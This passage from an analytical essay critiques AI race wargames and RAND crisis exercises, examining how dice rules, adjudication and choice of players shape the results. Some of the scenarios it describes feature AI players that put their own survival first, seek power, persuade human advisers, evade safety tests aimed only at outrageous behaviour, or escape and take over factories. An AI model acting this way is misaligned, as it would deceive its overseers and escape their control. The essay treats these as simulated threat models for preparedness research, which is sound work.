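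The designers could instead have made one roll for everybody, on the assumption that all the teams use the same safety methods and so succeed or fail together. They could also have assumed that a single safe system could contain the unsafe ones.

| Rule for the last roll | One deployer | Two deployers | Three deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rolls, and one failure spoils the ending | 80% | 64% | 51% |
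| One roll for all | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Separate rolls, and one safe system is enough | 80% | 96% | 99% |

Players who make the same decisions would learn that a crowded finish is dangerous under the first rule but the safest kind under the third. The first rule makes sense if a single runaway system can ruin everything and the laboratories' safety methods have little in common. If the laboratories copy or steal each other's methods, a single roll is closer to the truth. Playing the game can't settle which rule is right, because the designers have to choose one before play begins.

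The same rule affects whether a team deploys at all. Suppose one team is about to deploy and a second is deciding whether to deploy too. If the second team holds back, there is an 80 per cent chance that the world is safe and its rival wins. If it deploys, there is a 64 per cent chance that both win. Assuming the second team values a shared victory as much as a sole one and a catastrophe at nothing, it will deploy if it values its rival's victory at less than four-fifths of its own.

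In Intelligence Rising, an extra deployer increases the danger even if every team is as careful as before, which is not true of an extra rival in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

Some findings follow from what the designers set out to show. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they built the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for states unless governments regulate early or invest in foresight, and they report that companies outpaced governments in most games. The limit on actions also favors companies. A company advances its technology by allocating talent, which doesn't use up a policy action, but a government normally has to use one of its two actions per turn for each new rule. Over five turns, or ten simulated years, it gets ten actions. If a turn produces three concerns and no action covers more than one, at least one concern goes unanswered no matter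 who plays the government. But players choose how to use the ten actions, so a government team that uses none of them on future dangers reveals something about how its members think.

The speed of progress is also a design decision. In their account of the first version, Avin and colleagues acknowledged that the timeline was faster than many experts expected, and said they told players this after every game. They wanted a dramatic setting, and they thought decision-makers should prepare in case transformative AI did arrive within decades. Gruetzemacher and colleagues confirm that they set progress faster than their own median estimates so that players would come to see rapid progress as possible. A fast timeline also had a practical advantage, because players can still use what they know about today's governments if AI takes only ten years to transform the world.

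The worked turn shows how the dice produce such a schedule. Alphabet and Tencent each had a 70 per cent chance of reaching the second language level, so there was a 91 per cent chance that at least one would. If each of four levels requires one such success, reaching the last takes between four and five turns on average, or about nine years at two years per turn. With three-year turns, the same throws and the same choices by the players would end the race more than four years later.

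The designers later found, to their chagrin, that their sped-up timeline had been surprisingly accurate. This reflects well on their judgement in 2019 and 2020, but the arrival date in any particular game still isn't evidence, because the players had only a small part in setting it.

The contrast between the American and Chinese governments also comes partly from the rules. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. In the game, American power can change hands every second turn, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues list no equivalent for China. An American team therefore has more occasions to reverse its policy, though the players decide how sharply to do so.

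Nationalisation works in a similar way. When an American team tries to take over a company, the facilitator may demand extra rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. If each roll has a 56 per cent chance of success, an attempt that needs three rolls succeeds only 17 per cent of the time. American presidents probably would meet more resistance than Chinese ones, but if American takeovers are rarer in the games, that is partly because the facilitator assumed they would be harder.

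Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that states often try to build up soft, hard or cyber power, and connect this to the rule that a lead in any of these is a way to win. A designer could remove that victory condition to see how much of the build-up remained.

### Checks a designer can make

The most direct way to find out whether a rule caused a result is to change only that rule and play again with similar people. If companies still outrun governments when governments have four policy actions per turn instead of two, the limit of two was not the main cause. One change can matter a great deal, as adding shared risks did in Root's model.

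Designers can do some of this before they invite any players. The table of safety rolls needs only a few multiplications. For longer chains of events, a programmer can code the dice rules and simulate a few thousand games in which teams choose their moves at random. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe global stability falling from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. If it fell just as far with random moves, the fall would be poor evidence about how people govern. A much smaller fall with random moves would make the players' decisions a likelier explanation. But policy actions are open-ended, so the programmer has to invent a list of them for the simulated teams to choose from.

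A variant that changes many rules at once may be a good game, but it can't help explain the original's results. *AGI development role-playing game*, a variant that one player of Intelligence Rising wrote up for 8 to 20 people, has a fifth team for the AI alignment community, who work on making AI do what its developers intend. Each team has secret goals and weaknesses. Each round covers three simulated years, during which a team may take one private action and two public ones. The game makers invent five to eight developments per round in response to the teams' actions, and play stops after the fifth round, whether or not anyone has built AGI. If this variant led to more cooperation than the original, nobody could tell whether the alignment team, the secret goals or the fixed ending had made the difference.

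Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the games that used the policy tree out of their analysis, which avoided mixing two sets of rules. Comparing games with and without the tree could show whether governments act earlier when they have researched policies in front of them, provided that similar groups played both versions.

Outsiders can run these checks only if they have the rules, and the facilitator's rules matter as much as the players'. The core rules of *The Treacherous Turn*, a role-playing game in which the players jointly portray an AGI, are online and include advice for the person who portrays the rest of the world. To repeat a result from Intelligence Rising, outsiders would need to know how many successes a hack requires and how safety research changes the last roll. They would also need to know which version was played, since CSER lists five, including an online game, a board game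 and a free-form role-play for large groups.

The published rules should also include background assumptions. The designers assumed that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC would be producing in Arizona by 2026 or 2027, and later noted that the date had moved to 2028. A blockade of Taiwan in 2027 would do more damage to American companies if the Arizona factory weren't running yet. One drawback of publishing the rules is that players who know the exact odds may base their decisions on them instead of on their roles. A designer can avoid this by giving players a short version before the session and releasing the rest afterwards.

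Before the first session, the designer should also write down which outcomes the rules make impossible or very unlikely. For Intelligence Rising, the list would include a start-up that overtakes the large companies and stays ahead. The game treats outside start-ups as sudden shocks, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that small start-ups were producing the best-performing AI. A long halt in AI progress is also unlikely, because the facilitator can introduce a discovery by someone outside the game. The slides for players list no way to win by keeping the world stable and never deploying. Even if every team keeps to a treaty until the technology looks very safe, the game typically still ends with a dice roll.

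The list should also cover missing players. The designers of the early free-form games tried out other teams and found that those with neither advanced AI research nor the authority to govern it had few options and rarely changed the outcome. They took this as a reason to keep the number of teams small. But the facilitators decided how much such a team could achieve, so the test depended on the same judgement it was meant to check.

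## Choosing players and deciding outcomes

Even detailed rules don't cover every plan that players think up, so a facilitator has to decide whether the other plans work. Two sessions with the same rules can therefore end very differently if they have different players or a different facilitator.

### Ways of deciding what happens

In free adjudication, the facilitator decides what happens. If the Chinese team announces that its spies will steal the leading American company's newest model, the facilitator thinks for a few seconds and tells the players the result. This is the fastest method, and it works for any plan the players invent. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) warns that role play pushes a game strongly towards free adjudication, or even towards letting the players settle outcomes among themselves.

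The drawback is that nobody can check the adjudicators' rulings. Adjudicators often work in a hurry and in what Tecott (2022, *Article Review 157*) calls a "black box", and they have teaching or research goals of their own. Some steer the game in the direction they want without admitting it.

Small differences in how generously facilitators set the odds compound over several actions. Suppose a pause in AI development requires winning over the companies, winning over the rival government and getting inspectors into the data centres. If the facilitator gives each action a 60 per cent chance of success, 22 per cent of games will produce a pause, compared with 6 per cent if each has a 40 per cent chance. Players hearing a single ruling would find either 60 or 40 per cent reasonable.

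Under fixed rules, the theft might always need two successes on three dice. Every team in every session then faces the same odds, which the designers can calculate in advance. But those odds may be wrong, and the error then repeats in every session. Curry (2020), in *Professional wargaming*, reviewed a sample of declassified professional games, from the British War Office's rules of 1896 to recent games about Ukraine, and found significant errors. Military designers can at least compare their tables with past battles, but designers of AI race games have no equivalent record. Fixed rules also can't cover everything that players try. Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, observes that organisers often adopt a method out of necessity rather than choice, and that games played round a table tend to use looser methods.

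Matrix games fall between the two. Chris Engle, an American psychologist, invented them in 1988, and hobbyists played them for nearly 20 years before professionals took them up, according to Wargame Developments' *Types of Wargame*. The Chinese team would have to argue that its theft would work, perhaps by saying that it has recruited an employee at the company. Its opponents would reply that the company monitors large transfers of data. In the procedure Turnitsa describes, the referee then sets a probability, say 30 per cent, and a dice roll decides whether the theft succeeds. Everyone hears the reasons, and a note-taker can write them down.

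This takes several minutes per action and favours players who argue well. It also lets the players' shared beliefs influence the odds. If everybody present thinks that AI companies have hopeless security, nobody will argue that a company's defences might hold. Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA told a US Naval War College forum in February 2022 that matrix games are limited in dealing with surveillance and with the effects of cyber and space operations, according to the forum's proceedings (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022, *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches*). Cyber operations are a large part of what teams attempt in AI race games.

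A fourth option is a "white cell", a separate group that decides outcomes, like the control group in Schelling's Berlin games. Its members can include specialists and can correct one another. But the organisers have to find these people, the players have to wait for their decisions, and the distance between the two groups' rooms can cause mistakes.

Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, told the forum about one of the few Cold War games in which players used nuclear weapons. The Soviet team had submitted a contingent order for a pre-emptive strike, but never got the chance to give the order itself. Someone at the forum suspected that the control group had caused the nuclear use by not asking the team whether it still wanted to strike. "Much easier to draft a contingent order than to actually give the order," he said. An AI company's plan to deploy its model "if China is about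 to" is also a contingent order, and an adjudicator should confirm it with the team before carrying it out.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project relies mainly on free adjudication. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen people round a conference table. The roles included a US president and a chief of staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety community. A facilitator from the project guided the game. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months, during which AI advanced at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Another player said a session lasted more than six hours.

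Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI. He began by rolling dice to determine its values because, in the project's view, nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. The resulting AI wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if forced to choose. The other players had to infer its values from its behaviour.

Rolling for the AI's values stops the facilitator from making the AI hostile for the sake of a good story. The designers still choose the possible values and their odds, so if the AI were often hostile across many sessions, that would mostly reflect the designers' views about alignment.

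Adler points out a harder problem, which is that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than his. The game master can compensate by letting the AI's plans succeed more often than a human's would, but has no basis for deciding how much more often.

A player who took part in two variants of the exercise described how much this matters. In both, one government was more worried about AI and more competent than the players expected it to be in reality, while the other players acted as they thought their real counterparts would. In "Plan A", the American government led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. The AIs won easily in "Optimal China", where the Chinese government found both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable.

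The player attributed this to bargaining power. In Plan A, the United States would probably win the race if talks failed, so China was glad to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. In the other game, China couldn't threaten to win without a deal, because it had less computing power and influence abroad. It couldn't even win over Brazil, an economic partner that was afraid to oppose the Americans.

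Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought that China could have played more aggressively. The scenario also starts only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. China may have lost because its real-world position is weak, because the person cast to play it was timid, or because the designers started the game late. One game of each variant isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, especially since the AI's goals were drawn anew each time.

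The AI in Optimal China sought power but kept to some ethical limits. The American companies missed this because they tested mainly for outrageous behaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. One of its goals was to follow its specification, the document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. For reference, the players used OpenAI's current specification, which ranked obedience to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) second only to principles such as human rights. During a power struggle inside an American company, it therefore mattered who physically controlled the computers and wrote the prompt.

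Much of the AIs' success came from persuasion. Past a certain level of capability, everyone who mattered needed AI advisers, and the AIs exploited every conflict between humans. The same player wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the game. No rule can settle how persuasive a superintelligent adviser would be. If the game master rules that a president believes whatever the AI says, the AI has nearly won, but if the person playing the president may refuse, the AI is only as persuasive as the person playing it.

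### What players said the format could not do

Some readers of that account doubted that one person could represent all the world's AIs, because they expected thousands or millions of systems of similar ability with separate goals. Another participant replied that a handful of factions was a fair approximation. Computing power was very unevenly spread in the game, the participant said, so the five largest groups of AIs held something like 90 per cent of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. The participant conceded that nobody can list millions of goals.

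Adjudication frustrated players more. One of them had tried both the AI Futures exercise and The Endgame, a game for about 40 people by D. Scott Phoenix. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, this player wished both games had given accurate responses to people's creative strategies instead of what the game master had time to improvise. The Endgame took an hour and a half over three rounds. If each of 40 players tries one thing per round, the game master has at most 45 seconds for each ruling. The same player thought they had learned about as much from The Endgame as from the AI Futures exercise, which was at least four times as long. Careful rulings may therefore matter less for teaching than designers assume.

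The post itself, by a game designer who had played The Endgame, is more critical. Players could declare almost anything, from a new model to a cyberattack, but couldn't know what the game master would allow. The three people playing the public spent two rounds complaining and then attempted some sort of coup against the US government, which nobody resolved. Some testers weren't sure whether the AI team represented a superintelligence or human criminals with a hacked model. The designer would limit teams with five resources (fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital) and have the AI players mostly watch at first, then gain abilities as companies release better models.

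Another commenter suggested giving the AI's role to an online audience, who could work together and think much faster than the people in the room. That would partly address Adler's worry about not being a superintelligence. But a crowd could still only think of plans that a human can think of, and it would probably leak the AI's goals.

### Who plays whom

The Chinese leaders are usually played by Westerners who rely on Western news and analysis, so the Chinese team's actions are mainly evidence of what Westerners expect China to do. Tecott names the portrayal of adversaries as one of the main obstacles to applying the results of any wargame to the real world. The obstacle is worse in a race game than in most others because each side's pace depends on what it thinks the other will do. If the Chinese team races because its players assume China would, the American team's fears come true only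 because both teams formed their view of China from the same Western sources.

American players also have trouble playing their own government. In Intelligence Rising, an election can replace the president halfway through, but the same players continue, and they tend to be poor at switching between presidents of different parties. After spending an hour building an agreement with China, they might have to play a president who wants to abandon it. If they keep defending the agreement instead, the game will make American commitments look more durable than they are.

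Many players also come from communities that worry about AI risk. The Endgame's test took place in Berkeley, a centre of AI safety work, and the designer who criticised it expects a new version to attract many AI safety people too. Such players know the technical arguments, which saves time. But they may also spot warning signs that a finance minister would miss, making the governments they play more alert than real ones would be. If the facilitator comes from the same community, players may accept a ruling that an unsafe model escapes and takes over, whereas telecoms regulators would ask how it did so.

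Organisers often try to solve these problems by inviting more senior people. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue in *Wargaming for International Relations research* that wargames may be more realistic than surveys, partly because elite players resemble real decision-makers more than typical survey samples do. Tecott, who reviewed the article, finds this plausible but notes that it still needs testing. Even if wargames are more realistic than surveys, they may not be realistic enough, since no player faces the real destruction of a city.

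Pauly's work on nuclear weapons offers some indirect evidence. He read the records of Cold War games with senior American policymakers and found them reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when doing so would have helped them and the control group asked outright whether they would. By contrast, Burns and colleagues report from his talk that nearly 20 per cent of the American public supports nuclear use in surveys, and some studies find that the public would accept it even against cities. Members of the public might therefore be more willing to escalate than the officials they stand in for.

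But the two groups differed in more than expertise, since the officials argued with colleagues in a room while the survey respondents answered a question. One person at the forum thought players had not wanted their peers to see them as warmongers after the game. To find out how much expertise matters, researchers would have to run the same game with officials and students.

In games about AI, it isn't clear who the experts are. A former deputy minister knows how a cabinet reaches a decision but may not know what a company can do with a stolen model, and a machine-learning researcher is likely to have the opposite problem. It makes more sense to choose players role by role than to ask whether the whole group is expert. Students may be good players if the game is meant to teach them.

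### Remedies and their limits

When China is played badly, organizers usually add a regional specialist, either to the Chinese team or as an adviser to the adjudicator. Specialists can correct basic errors, such as a Chinese company openly defying the Party. But their knowledge of how Beijing has behaved over trade and Taiwan is only an indirect guide to what it would do about AGI, and they disagree with each other. If two are available, putting them in separate sessions and comparing the results is better than having them negotiate a compromise version of China.

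A language model isn't an easy substitute for a human player. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a wargame about Arctic defence, found that off-the-shelf models playing Russia tended to behave like a highly rational state. They could underrepresent the leaders' psychology, the regime's incentives and political volatility, even when the organisers gave them structured prompts and a simple model of Russian priorities.

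If the president loses an election during the game, new players can take over as the new administration, preferably people who have worked for the other party. This requires several busy people to wait outside for two hours, and they won't play if the president wins.

Rotating the facilitators shows how much a game's outcome depends on who runs it, since governments might collapse under one facilitator and cope under another. Rotation helps less when the same designers trained all the facilitators. It also doesn't remove the facilitators' influence on what the organisers later report. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their patterns from the experiences of the people who had run the 43 games, so the people who made the rulings also supplied much of the evidence about what happened.

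Organisers can have rulings made by someone who didn't design the game and has less reason to want it to teach a particular lesson. A newcomer will be slower and will misread some rules, so the designer can stay to explain them, as long as someone else sets the odds.

The easiest remedy is for the adjudicator to write down the action, the odds and the main reason for each ruling before anyone rolls the dice, because a reason written afterwards tends to justify the result. At half a minute per ruling, this would add six and a half minutes to the worked turn of Intelligence Rising. After the session, the organisers can show two outsiders the actions without the results, ask them for odds and compare their answers with the adjudicator's.

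Organisers should also record players' reasons. Burns and colleagues recommend move sheets, where teams write down their intentions, and surveys after each move about what they thought the other side meant. Suppose the American team records an export ban as a warning, and the Chinese team describes it in the survey as an attack. The organisers then know that the misunderstanding arose between the players, not from a ruling. However, surveys can be too coarse to catch this, and a question such as "Did you consider a cyberattack?" may give a team the idea.

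### Software as adjudicator

Language models can rule on almost any action within seconds, which would relieve an overworked game master. According to *Snow Globe* (2025), most earlier attempts to automate wargames limited players to a fixed menu of moves. The paper's own system, built on language models, can respond to any move and introduce unexpected events.

The Providence platform tried software adjudication in 2026 with The Great Panic, a game about a zombie outbreak. The player who led the American team and came second describes it in Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?* Each turn, teams received a briefing and a page of invented news, negotiated with one another and submitted their actions in prose. The software then resolved the actions and produced the next briefing. The news grew from seven headlines to fourteen after one turn, far more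 than a human facilitator could write between rounds.

In the first turn, the American player offered the Association of Southeast Asian Nations a joint task force against the outbreak, partly to gain influence in China's neighbourhood. In the second, the player made almost the same offer to the African Union and urged it to denounce Russia and China. The news reported that both task forces had been formed. Perhaps both organisations would have accepted, but a language model may also tend to grant any request that sounds reasonable, and headlines give results without reasons. Organisers could check by submitting the same action twenty times, then another twenty times in clumsy prose. If the clumsy version fails more often, outcomes depend partly on how well players write.

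Contrary Research has built a race game for five teams, inspired by *AI 2027*, in which an AI game master resolves all the actions at once. Its makers advertise that the game has no dice or luck and that outcomes depend on the quality of a team's strategy. Without dice, however, players lose the opportunity to object to a stated probability, such as 30 per cent, before the roll. Chance may also still affect the outcome, because language models usually generate text partly at random, so identical moves can lead to different results without anyone seeing the odds.

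Others have kept a person in charge. In a wargame at the US Army War College, faculty ruled on students' moves with help from a language model, according to War Room, the college's online journal. *Rehearsing the future*, which introduces a free single-player exercise run by AI, asks whether it is responsible to leave scoring to AI, and suggests combining digital tools with in-person sessions. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes an experiment that November that used AI in every part of a wargame at once. This is a good way to find practical problems, but it makes the AI's performance as an adjudicator hard to judge.

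In a race game, an AI model could sensibly draft the arguments for and against an action and write the news afterwards, while a human game master sets the odds and rolls the dice. The game master would have to set the odds before reading any verdict from the model, because a tired game master will simply adopt it. The organisers should also consider who made the model. If OpenAI is a team in the game, an OpenAI model shouldn't decide whether OpenAI's safety measures work.

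## Running a two-hour crisis exercise

A crisis exercise follows a script, which avoids most of the adjudication problems of a race game. RAND also made its Day After AGI exercises easy to repeat. Players need no preparation and a session lasts two hours, so RAND can run the same scenario with former deputy secretaries one week and junior analysts the next. The drawback of a script is that the players' decisions can't change what happens to them.

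### The procedure

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which 10 to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting, and tries to draw a response from everyone. The role-play is light, so whoever plays the Treasury Secretary, for example, speaks for the department's interests but doesn't have to imitate any real Treasury Secretary. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and anything the scenario doesn't mention is the same as today, so officials can use what they already know.

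1. An expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions.
2. The facilitator leads a discussion of aims and options, including courses of action that the players' staffs have supposedly prepared. The group works towards a recommendation to the president.
3. The crisis moves on, usually for the worse, and the players go through another briefing and another discussion.
4. The facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first recommendation.
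5. In some runs, the players also work back to the present and say what the government could have done to prevent the crisis or soften it.

The fifth step was the purpose of the original Day After method, but it comes last, so it is the easiest to lose when a discussion overruns. An organiser who wants recommendations should reserve time for it. If instructions and briefings take half an hour, 14 players have less than six and a half minutes each to speak, and players who are used to chairing meetings will probably take more. Asking everyone to write down a recommendation before each discussion takes about two minutes and records opinions that quieter players may never voice.

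Someone also needs to record the expert's answers, because they become part of the scenario. If one group learns from the expert that the attackers can't reach military networks, and another group never asks, the two groups have faced different crises.

A dedicated notetaker records the discussion. RAND analysts who watched the session then review the notes from all the runs. They look for the issues players were trying to make sense of, the information players wanted, the capabilities they wished they had, and the playbooks (plans that set out in advance who does what) that need to be written. Notetakers record both the needs that players state and those that the discussion only implies, so some items on the final lists are the analysts' interpretation. Marking the two kinds separately in the notes would let readers see which items the players had asked for.

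### Robot Insurgency, turn by turn

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players must decide whom they suspect, how the government should respond and how it could prevent another attack.

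All four groups discussed who the culprit was, because their advice depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | What it requires of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Nothing: China is the enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Membership, if possible |
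| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks before the agent spreads further | Rapid cooperation |

A government can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so players wanted much faster ways to trace an AI-enabled attack. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested hardening critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But not knowing whether more attacks were coming pushed them towards more aggressive and disruptive action.

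Every group also doubted that the government could shut down connected machines on a large scale. Players would have preferred to switch off only the riskiest ones, but didn't know which those were. Some proposed building physical shutdown switches into the machines, since an attacker who controls the software could disable any other kind.

In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. A group that had recommended mobilising against China would now have to explain to the president why the government needs China's help.

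Players in every run said cooperation with China would be vital, and wanted a back channel for discussing rogue AI to have been in place before the crisis. They also wanted to attack the agents but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which knock out electronics. In two runs, players argued about what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others objected that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

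Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone networks that officials would use to coordinate. One group is enough, because whether the point is right doesn't depend on how many people think of it. Agreement between groups matters more for preferences, such as wanting to work with China, because these may depend on who is in the room.

Fifty people took part in the four runs. Seventeen were current or former principals or staff of the US government, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, while all 11 players in the fourth came from government. Comparing those two runs could roughly show whether experience in government changes the advice. But Smith and colleagues report results for "all" or "two" exercises without saying which two, and they changed the scenario slightly between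 runs.

The players wished for seven capabilities and five playbooks, none of which would require AI developers to build or test their systems differently. By contrast, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments and developers foster strong safety cultures and make systems secure by design. The players probably left out such measures because their scenario begins after the agents have escaped, when it is too late to train them differently. To get ideas about prevention, an organiser could start the scenario earlier, for example on the day an engineer first notices an agent copying itself.

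### The other scenarios

RAND ran Two Moonshots, the scenario about China's $200 billion AGI programme, six times. In the second turn, an American company that claims to have reached AGI asks for direct government support. Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules to speed up American companies. They also looked for ways to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They wanted the government to be able to check the company's claim and China's timetable.

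Predd and colleagues report that players disagreed about what mattered most. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American progress, while those who put safety first would give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Players who expected whoever reached AGI first to gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

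The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues assumes that two governments see the danger the same way. In Two Moonshots, even members of a single government disagreed about it after hearing the same briefing. The exercise can't show which side would win the argument in a real cabinet, because RAND decided who attended.

Cyber Surprise begins when American intelligence discovers LING MAO, a Chinese AI system that automates software engineering, including the repair of security holes. American spies start losing access to Chinese networks they have been able to enter for years. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American factories, banks and telecoms companies, and disrupt Taiwan as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to Beijing but isn't conclusive.

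The newsletter commentary *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* summarises RAND's report on six sessions in 2025 and calls the players' willingness to escalate striking. Many wanted to sabotage LING MAO or exploit the remaining American access before it disappeared, and some raised the possibility of acquiring the model through an intelligence operation. Several saw the choice as "use it or lose it." But the designers had given players a reason to hurry by writing the loss of access into the scenario. Running it again with stable access would show how much of the aggression came from that deadline.

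In the game Societal Warfare, China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about job losses and unsafe AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games between June 2025 and April 2026. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and cyber intrusion apart in time to act. They judged that ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be too weak or too slow. They also noticed that state and local officials could face the attacks first, without clear communication with Washington.

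RAND also reports that the hostile messages succeeded because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. The games are poor evidence for this finding because the players were acting as cabinet members, nobody played the public, and the designers had written the campaign. The finding describes how the players explained scripted events, and testing their explanation would require surveys or experiments with real audiences.

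In Viral Uplift, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND ran it ten times with 119 participants. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. They ranked better biological surveillance and early warning above all other capabilities. This recommendation doesn't depend much on the scenario being realistic, because early warning would also help against a natural virus.

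RAND has also begun to combine scenarios. One synthesis covers 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, European Energy, and one about energy on the Korean Peninsula. It examines what institutions would need if they lost public legitimacy, economic stability and technical control. Combining such different crises is useful because a plan that helps in all five is a safer choice than one that helps only against rogue agents.

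RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers another 26 games, from April 2025 to May 2026. Players in nearly every game warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment systems could respond. They also expected income tax revenue to fall just as demand for public spending rose. They saw no easy way out of the race with China, since rapid adoption of AI could lead to unrest at home and slow adoption could cause the country to lose economic and geopolitical ground.

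RAND used an internal AI tool to synthesise the notes from these games, then reviewed the results for accuracy and completeness. A tool that looks for common themes may understate a disagreement or omit a point that only one player made. The organisers could check for this by having someone who hasn't seen the tool's output summarise five sessions by hand.

Adding up the numbers of games in these RAND reports would probably count some sessions twice, because Business and Civil Society appears in both syntheses and the dates overlap. Some of the 17 games in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games*, which date from October 2025 to February 2026, may also be double-counted.

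### Useful lists and a scripted rival

The lists from different scenarios overlap a lot. Players want to know sooner who is behind an attack, understand what AI systems can do, have closer links with the companies that build them, and have plans ready before a crisis. Governments may well lack all of these, but RAND also asks every group what it lacks, and people usually name something when asked.

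The most useful items are the ones someone can check outside the exercise. Suppose players say that nobody has the authority to make a company disable its delivery robots. A government lawyer can check this the next morning, and if the players were right, the gap exists whether or not robots ever attack anyone. It is just as easy to check whether an emergency plan exists and whether its telephone numbers still work.

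The lists are weaker as a guide to spending. Smith and colleagues pick out three priorities from Robot Insurgency, none of which the players had to pay for: rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan. An organiser could give each player 100 points to divide among the proposed capabilities, which would at least show what they would give up. Smith and colleagues suggest a more demanding test, in which future players start with a capability that earlier groups wanted, such as rapid attribution. If they still couldn't agree on a response, slow attribution wasn't the main obstacle.

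The exercises can't show how a rival would react, because events follow a script. A group in Robot Insurgency might shut down half the country's data centres in the first turn, and the agents would still spread, so the exercise isn't a wargame in the strict sense. Players who proposed a back channel to Beijing never learned whether anyone there would answer, and those who proposed sabotaging LING MAO never faced retaliation. Their proposals show what they would try, given the briefing, but not whether it would work.

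An easy improvement is to write two or three versions of the second turn and let the facilitator choose the one that best fits the group's recommendation. Better still, two or three people who know China well could sit in another room and decide during a break how to reply to the recommendation. They would have only a few minutes, and the session would overrun. When the reaction is the main question, organisers need a different kind of game. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes one such game, developed by RAND, about how AGI affects relations between states.

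### Playing as preparation

A scripted rival matters less if the exercise is mainly for the players' benefit. Girven says the goal of RAND's series is preparedness rather than prediction.

Peter Perla and Ed McGrady, two American wargamers, made the best-known argument for this use of games in their article "Why Wargaming Works" (2011). They argue that a game puts players inside a story and makes them responsible for their decisions, so they absorb the experience more deeply than a report. A minister who has had to choose in a game between mobilising against China and calling Beijing may remember why attribution matters for longer than if they had read a memo about it.

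A description of gaming at RAND Europe, published by RAND, also presents games as a way to teach in an "engaging, visceral manner." The Irregular Warfare Center's *Utopia or Oblivion* describes games as "synthetic experiences" and bases part of its case for their benefits on what Valens Global, the company that ran its wargame, saw in its own games. A company that runs games knows a lot about how players behave, but it has an interest in finding that games work.

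Perla and McGrady warn that players can absorb bad lessons as easily as good ones. In Robot Insurgency, the players learn within a week who attacked them. An official who remembers that may wait for certainty in a real attack and lose time that a less experienced colleague would have used.

Much of the evidence that players learn from these exercises comes from what they say afterwards. Adler, who played the AI in the AI Futures Project's exercise, wrote that it had changed how he thought about AI risk. But he was an AI researcher who had chosen to spend his time on the subject, so his experience is weak evidence of what a finance minister would learn.

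RAND's procedure comes close to taking a measurement when the facilitator asks the players to reconsider their first-turn advice. However, they have just learned who the attacker was, so a change of mind may only reflect that information. Girven also hopes the series will show how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. To measure that, someone would have to judge which decisions were good, and nobody knows the right decisions in a hypothetical crisis.

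A better test would compare players with similar people who only read the briefing papers. Both groups would advise on a new crisis before the exercise, a week after it and six months after it. Judges who didn't know who had played would check, for example, whether people asked for evidence before blaming a country and whether they knew which agency could order a shutdown. If the readers did as well as the players, the organisers could send out the papers instead of running the exercise.

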